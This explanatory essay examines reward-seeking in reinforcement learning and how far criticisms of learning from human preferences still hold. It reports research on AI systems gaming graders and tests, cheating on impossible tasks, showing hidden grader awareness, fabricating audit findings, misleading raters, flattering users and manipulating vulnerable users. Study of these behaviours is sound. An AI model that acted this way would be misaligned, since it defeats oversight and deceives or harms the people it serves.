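A developer who finds that a model has learned a trick in one environment might add many others in which the trick fails. This should work against narrow habits, but it may be less effective against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model can adapt to each new grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for such effects. It treats a model's behaviour as a collection of traits that become more or less common during training, and measures the training pressures that drive the change. The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

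The basic mechanism resembles natural selection. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, builds a toy model of reward-seeking on replicator dynamics, the standard mathematics of how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, if p is the share of answers that show a trait,

rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

In the mailing-list example with the incomplete test, the empty list earned 0.6 more than an honest attempt. When it makes up 1% of answers, the formula says its share grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.006. At 50%, the rate is 0.15, about 25 times as fast. So a trick can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. A trick that the model never tries has a p of zero, so it cannot spread.

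In the toy model, skills also improve with practice and can transfer between environments. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are spread over 1,000 environments instead of ten, the language model gets ten attempts, rather than 1,000, at learning the particular methods each environment requires. But if the habit of working out what the grader rewards transfers fully between environments, all 10,000 attempts reinforce it either way, so adding variety doesn't make that habit harder to learn.

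Developers have been moving towards this kind of variety, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek with V3.2.

The prediction depends on assumptions that may not hold. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking gives the model an average advantage and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. It also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help a reward-seeking model. The essay calls this last assumption unrealistic and warns against taking the details too seriously.

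Readers raised two further objections. First, arithmetic also transfers well between environments and isn't reward-seeking, so training on varied environments should favour honest general skills too. Second, if a reward-seeking model still needs the local skill to score well, thinking about the grader may waste effort. Neither objection weakens the case that variety favours general strategies, but they make it much less certain that the winning strategy will be reward-seeking.

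The argument also applies to reward models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Training can reinforce a way of thinking that raises either part. If the developer dropped the tests and kept the reward model, the agent could still earn more reward by working out what the reward model favours.

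### Christiano's warning and a failed replication

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

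The o3 experiment supports part of this account, since later checkpoints gave more weight to the grader. It provides much less evidence about a takeover. Breaking a promise about an editing tool in a short exercise takes far less ability than seizing and holding power, and Christiano's three-year forecast also depends on judgments about how capable models will become and how well people will control them.

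A few weeks later, vigji (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, though not as a direct answer to Christiano. In work done during a course, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, for which Ai2 has released checkpoints from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear, which vigji called "good for Olmo's alignment".

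The result is a counterexample to the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models, which have probably had far more of this training. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result can also mean that the invented documents failed to influence the model. They had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results.

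Reward-seeking might also be less harmful than it sounds. In the discussion below *Physics of RL*, its author suggests that a reward-seeking model could behave well in a new situation if it aimed for what a good reward model would reward there. It could also behave very badly. Much depends on what the model does when nobody is grading it, and training on graded tasks cannot directly show this.

### Whether reward hacking is becoming less common

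Some recent models cheat less in tests designed to tempt them. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that cannot be completed as assigned. The percentages show how often each model cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

| Type of task | Instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
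| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, and the instruction had a much larger effect on it. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can reduce reward hacking without giving up checkable tasks. But the rates are for tasks with no honest solution, so they do not show how often the models cheat in everyday work. One in five is still a high rate for a model that was just told not to cheat.

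The trend is not the same everywhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found.

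Counts of visible cheating can also fail to show that a model is aware of its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of its grader without cheating, but a developer who read only the written reasoning would not detect this awareness.

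### Faults of raters and faults of graders

Replacing a reward model trained on human choices with a test suite removes some faults and introduces others.

| Fault | Reward model trained on human choices | Program with tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards flattery | Yes, if raters liked it | No |
| Rewards length for its own sake | Often | No |
| Rewards a confident tone | Yes, if it impressed raters | No, but it rewards lucky guesses |
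| Ignores qualities that nobody specified | Less often, because raters may notice them | Yes |
| Has gaps that a model can learn to exploit | Yes | Yes |
| The model can alter the grader | Not by writing an ordinary answer | Yes, if it can edit the test files |

The first three faults come from raters' tastes, which a reward model learns. A program that checks only the final answer is not trained on ratings, so it does not pick up those tastes.

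Checkable rewards can still encourage overconfidence. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so training would favour guessing. The developer can fix this by deducting points for wrong answers, but then has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which an answer key doesn't specify.

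Both methods share the fifth fault. A learned reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, so both have gaps. But when someone discovers an exploit in a test suite, a programmer can often write a test that catches it every time, whereas correcting a reward model usually takes new data and more training, with less certain results.

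AI judges can have faults of both kinds. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour and found that the form of the judgment can make a difference.

The researchers' first reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were. Their second gave a pass or fail, using models in which they had planted a behaviour and so knew the right answer. The auditor exploited both, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

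Rosu and Wang then had an AI judge compare two investigations of the same model and choose the better one. This reward was harder to exploit than a pass-or-fail grade, even without a human judge. To discourage false alarms, they also used models with nothing planted in them for half of the training cases. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely flagged a model with nothing planted in it.

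## Which criticisms of learning from preferences still apply

Researchers published the best-known criticisms of learning from preferences between 2022 and 2025, when they could usually assume that a chat model had learned from people's comparisons. Each criticism depends on an assumption about how developers train models. Some of these assumptions no longer hold for mathematics and code, where developers have moved to other rewards, but they still hold for advice and conversation. The same criticism can therefore be outdated for one kind of task and correct for another.

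### Raters make mistakes, and models learn to exploit them

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate problems that better practice could fix from limitations that would require a method other than RLHF. They think developers could reduce the mistakes of tired or careless raters. But they consider it a fundamental limitation that people can be misled, because a reward model learns what people approve of, so a model in training can be rewarded for poor work that people approve of. In an earlier experiment they describe, people judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to an object instead of towards the object, because the two movements looked the same to them.

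In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap in 15,000 of Anthropic's recorded comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers. The bias was mild, since no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

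"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

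In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against such rewards makes a model better at persuading people that it is right. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and paid more for correct verdicts. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of the models' answers and programs more often.

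| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, with two unit tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reward in the programming experiment came from automated tests, although the result is often cited as evidence about human feedback. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model. Raters in their pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters correlated with one another (0.63).

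After this training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

The team then repeated the training with the full suites, which average 34 tests per problem. The programs became more accurate, and the rise in wrongly accepted programs was much smaller. The criticism therefore applies when a grader checks less than the task requires, as with a person who has ten minutes or a program that runs two tests.

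Dropping the preference stage might not remove sycophancy either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. The habit of abandoning a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models and present in every post-trained checkpoint. The checkpoints cover imitation training as well as preference training, so the habit does not seem to require a preference stage. It could still come from preferences indirectly, if the models imitated answers from other models that already had it.

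The shift away from human preference data greatly weakens the criticism that raters can accept persuasive wrong answers, but only for work that a thorough set of tests covers. Elsewhere, an AI judge with a rubric can make the same mistake, and there may be no person reading the answer.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

The second criticism is that a reward model only approximates raters' judgment, so training a language model hard to increase its reward score eventually produces answers that raters would consider worse. This would happen even if raters never made mistakes. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

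Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, trained a language model against the smaller reward models, and then scored its answers with the gold model.

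Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

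| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

The score from the smaller reward model rises with each row of this table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

The team also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The formula for this method is d × (α − β × d), a parabola. Gao and colleagues chose it using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it is more than a convenient fit. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. The KL penalty, which developers use partly to prevent this problem, did no better than stopping training early, though the team warns that this finding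 may depend on the experiment's settings.

The fall in quality helps identify the kind of error in the learned reward. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus well-behaved random noise with a third of quality's variance. Three quarters of any gain in reward would then be a gain in quality, and quality would keep rising as long as the reward did. Since quality fell, either the noise was less well behaved or training had found systematic errors in the reward.

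DPO has no separate reward model but is still prone to overoptimization, where too much optimization lowers the quality of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the 2022 study's formula for how quality changes with optimization also fits DPO and related methods well. Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made the decline worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 study as its closest predecessor, and notes that the earlier study never found a clear law for how the amount of preference data affects the quality curve.

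Developers seem to have taken this criticism more seriously than any other. DeepSeek and Amazon gave it as their reason for limiting their preference stages, so it explains part of the shift, and the shift in turn affects how far the criticism applies. If a program checks everything that matters, measured quality is the same as true quality, and the curve should not turn down.

Few rewards are that complete, and rubrics clearly are not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the rubric score a "training-time proxy objective", because an AI model decides whether an answer meets each criterion and is sometimes wrong. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), changing only the judge, with the same rubric, changed the trained model. The criticism of reward models therefore applies to rubrics and their judges too. It is uncertain how soon the decline begins when training uses rubrics.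 Gao and colleagues' reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, so their constants are a poor guide to a judge with 235 billion, like the one NVIDIA built for Nemotron 3 Super.

### Pooling raters hides disagreement

In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model treats the disagreement as noise around one shared score, although some of it comes from people wanting different things.

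Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people with different preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The standard loss produces this ranking even if the developer never chose the rule.

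In an invented example, 100 raters compare three answers to the question "Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back?" Answer A is a quick yes with a dose. Answer B explains how the drug works. Answer C opens with a warning that ibuprofen can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. The table shows how much each answer benefits each group, information the developer never sees.

| Group | A: quick | B: explained | C: warning |
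| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 people in a hurry | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 35 people who like to understand | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 people with kidney disease | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average benefit | 4.45 | 4.55 | 5.20 |
| First choices | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 62.5% | 67.5% | 20% |

Each of the last three rows has a different winner. The warning (C) does the most good on average, the quick answer (A) has the most first choices, and the explanation (B) wins the most comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model would score B about 1.5 points and A about 1.3 points above C, so training would push the model away from the warning, even though the warning helps the people who need it far more than it inconveniences the others.

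A better algorithm can't fix this from the same data. If the warning were worth 3 to the people with kidney disease instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but its average benefit would drop to 3.80 and B would be the better choice. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 45 people in a hurry falsely ranked the warning above the explanation, B would win only 45% of its comparisons and their favourite, A, would come first.

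*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should deliberately choose a rule for combining many people's preferences into one decision, with help from social choice theory, which studies such rules. In one of its examples, three established voting rules applied to the same 23 voters produce three different rankings, each with a different winner. Developers can use the theory to see which desirable properties each rule lacks, but not to find a perfect rule, because Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no ranking rule other than dictatorship meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same case and describes alignment as partly a search for fair principles for including people with different values.

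Combining comparisons made by different criteria can do similar damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and the one trained on both kinds of data did so 25.1% of the time. When the team instead predicted a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the low end of the range, the rate fell to 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness also fell by two points.

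This criticism applies only when people reasonably disagree about a question and the process doesn't record who they are. It has little force when a program checks a sum. Rubrics are an improvement for open-ended requests, because a physician can add the criterion "warns people with kidney disease" and give it a high weight. The conflict between criteria is then visible in the weights.

However, a rubric with one author has no disagreement to measure. In the ibuprofen example, a developer who kept each rater's identity could have found the 20 people whose choices differed from everyone else's. If a hurried employee had written the rubric alone, no record would show that those people existed. Conitzer and colleagues similarly argue that somebody must still decide who has a say in the principles of Constitutional AI. The criticism still applies to these requests, and the shift makes the disagreement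 harder to detect.

### Preferences that the system can change

The arguments so far assume that people's preferences are fixed, even if hard to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead models a person whose standards can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. That person can score the same event differently before and after the change.

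Suppose an assistant picks someone's news every week. At the start, this person gets a benefit of 6 from a week of careful reporting and 3 from a week of outrage. After one week of outrage, their tastes change, and they get 9 from outrage and 2 from careful reporting. The total benefit over four weeks depends on which tastes we count.

| Tastes used to judge | Four weeks of careful reporting | Four weeks of outrage |
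| --- | --- | --- |
| Those at the start | 24 | 12 |
| Those the person has each week | 24 | 30 |
| Those the person has after the change | 8 | 36 |

An assistant trained to maximise weekly ratings would provoke outrage. It could do so without saying anything false, and the user would sincerely report being satisfied.

Always using people's original tastes isn't a good solution either, because people are glad of some changes, such as learning to enjoy difficult music. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases. Each either permits some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system would be of little practical use.

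*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get approval. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

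The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how easily real people would be manipulated. It is better evidence of what the training rewards, because the models learned these tactics without being told to use them.

The criticism applies only when the reward depends on how people respond after the system has influenced them. A model has little opportunity to influence a contractor who makes a single comparison between two answers from strangers' chatbots, and the result of a unit test does not depend on anyone's tastes. The growth of checkable tasks therefore weakens the criticism for a large part of training.

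This criticism applies fully to products that learn from their own users, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI rewarded it for thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI said it would address the problem by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people regret the next day, but it also rewards influencing users over months, including changing what satisfies them. The criticism of these products has become stronger since 2022, because assistants that remember their users and talk to them daily have more chances to exert such influence than earlier chatbots had.

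### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make the most philosophical of the six criticisms. They object to a group of views they call preferentist, which hold that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are), and that an AI system is aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

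The first objection is that people form preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way to weigh one value against another. Someone choosing between a career and caring for a parent may find neither option better, without finding them exactly equal. A single reward number can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some preferences shouldn't guide a system. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes stories copied from copyrighted books, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may measure the users' enjoyment correctly, but it leaves out the claims of the books' writers. They suggest that a developer might give the copyright holders a veto, which no count of preferences would produce.

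"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. In this account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option. It respects the person's values even when they conflict with a passing request, and it refuses to harm others.

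The criticism is more moderate than the title suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks in which people readily trade values against each other, such as planning a trip or balancing correctness against length in mathematics homework. They also think RLHF already does something close to what they want. OpenAI's contractors judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, not whether they personally enjoyed them, so their choices were evidence about a norm that someone else had set.

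Rubrics and written specifications don't always answer these criticisms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Constitutional AI a step in the direction they recommend, but some rubrics, like Rubric-ARM's, resemble norms while only restating people's choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a model write a rubric for each pair of outputs, which can include images, and checks whether applying it selects the output that was originally preferred. If it doesn't, a model revises the rubric up to five times, and the rubric is discarded if it still fails, so the recorded preference always takes precedence over the criterion. About 87% of rubrics passed at once and fewer than 4% were discarded.

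A physician's criterion for a safe dose and a safety policy requiring a model to refuse popular but dangerous requests are both real norms. Developers who train models on them have accepted that preferences aren't the final standard.

The demand for negotiated criteria remains unmet. In most of the training described in public reports, the company or a contractor it hired wrote the criteria. Conitzer and colleagues point out that Anthropic said it chose the principles in its first constitution in a "fairly ad-hoc way" for research. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" when discussing a hypothetical AI that manages society for everyone's benefit. A chatbot has much less power, but a company that writes the norms for hundreds of millions of users raises a milder version of the same concern.

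People disagree about norms as well as preferences, so negotiating norms among all stakeholders would require some rule for settling disputes, which brings back the problems of pooling preferences. To train a model on the ideal of a good assistant, developers would also need many human judgments about what good assistance looks like. The criticism therefore doesn't justify collecting less human data. It mainly implies that developers should ask which answer a good assistant would give, rather than which answer someone likes.

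### Human judgment as a ceiling

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning. His example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo learned from winning and losing games. If its developers had instead asked people which of two board positions looked better and trained it on a model of their answers, AlphaGo would have learned to produce positions that look good to people, and would probably never have surpassed human players.

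The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton extended this argument in their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience*. They write that when people judge an action before seeing its consequences, a system can't discover strategies that those people undervalue. They want systems to learn mainly from measured consequences, such as an exam result or the outcome of an experiment.

Casper and colleagues list raters' difficulty in judging hard tasks among RLHF's fundamental limitations, and expect this to get worse as models become more capable than their raters. They cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

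People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce, so the ceiling that their judgement sets on a model is higher than it may sound. A reader can prefer the better of two novels without being able to write either. Some tasks have no such ceiling. If the aim is to comfort someone, that person's reaction is part of what success means, so a model can't comfort them better than they are able to notice.

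For mathematics and code, checkable rewards almost entirely remove the limit that evaluators' judgment places on what a model can learn. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one that no mathematician would have thought promising. This is the clearest case where moving away from human preference data resolves a criticism, and Karpathy, Silver and Sutton would probably see it as following their advice. The limit remains for long reports, legal strategy and other work that people or AI judges still have to assess by reading.

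### The choice of what to check

A common reply to the argument about ceilings is that somebody has to choose what to check, and that this choice is a value judgment. A program can verify that an answer passes a test, but it can't determine whether the test is worth using.

Suppose a developer trains a model to schedule operations in a hospital. Under one schedule, nine patients wait one hour and the tenth waits 21 hours, an average of three hours. Under another, all ten wait four hours. A program can calculate the average and longest waits without error. If the reward is for a short average wait, training favours the first schedule, and if it is for keeping the longest wait short, training favours the second. Making the model more capable than any human scheduler doesn't help decide which of these to reward.

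Developers make the same kind of choice throughout post-training. They decide how many environments to devote to software and how many to medicine, and whether to penalize a wrong answer more than no answer. When they use rubrics, they also choose the judge that applies them.

The reply is compatible with the argument of Karpathy, Silver and Sutton, because they discuss how well a model can do at a given task, and the hospital example concerns which task to give it. If both points are true, the choice of task matters more, because a model with no ceiling on its performance will optimize a badly chosen measure further than people could have.

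The stronger form of the reply includes the claim that fewer people now make these judgments, with less of a public record. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34, while Anthropic reported that 68% of its raters were white. Both companies also published how often raters agreed. These figures let outsiders, including Casper and colleagues, criticise the choice of raters. Reports from 2026 sometimes give the number of environments and datasets, as NVIDIA's do, but they contain much less information about who chose the tasks, wrote the rubrics or set the weights, or whether those people disagreed.

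But raters never had as much power as this comparison implies, because a few employees were already setting the standards in 2022. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, and gave them instructions on what to look for. Casper and colleagues call the wording of such instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice", whose effects nobody had publicly studied.

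Even a contractor following instructions could prefer an answer for a reason that no researcher had considered, and that choice would enter the data. A test suite can't record a consideration that its author left out. As checkable rewards spread, the value judgments of a few people therefore reach the model with less interference from raters, which strengthens the criticism that those few people decide what the model learns to value. A company could offset much of this effect by publishing its tasks, rubrics and weights and inviting objections.

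### Verdicts

| Argument | Premise it needs | Where a program can check the result | Where it cannot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters err and can be misled | The grader checks less than the task requires | Much weaker if the tests are thorough; otherwise moves to the tests | Stands for raters; moves to AI judges |
| Optimizing a learned reward lowers true quality | The reward is an imperfect approximation, and training goes far | Much weaker, except for gaps in the tests | Moves from reward models to rubrics and judges |
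| Pooling raters hides disagreement | People reasonably differ, and nobody records who they are | Mostly irrelevant | Stands; rubrics expose conflicts between criteria but can hide conflicts between people |
| The system can change people's preferences | The reward depends on people whom the system has influenced | Much weaker | Stronger for products that learn from their own users |
| Preferences are the wrong target | Developers treat preferences as the final standard | Mostly irrelevant to narrow tasks | Partly granted: many developers now use written norms, but companies choose them |
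| Human judgment is a ceiling | The reward can't recognise work that its judges undervalue | Answered | Stands, except where people's reactions define success |
| Reply to the ceiling argument: choosing what to check is a value judgment | Someone must select the tasks, tests and weights | Stronger | Stronger for rubrics written by a few people |
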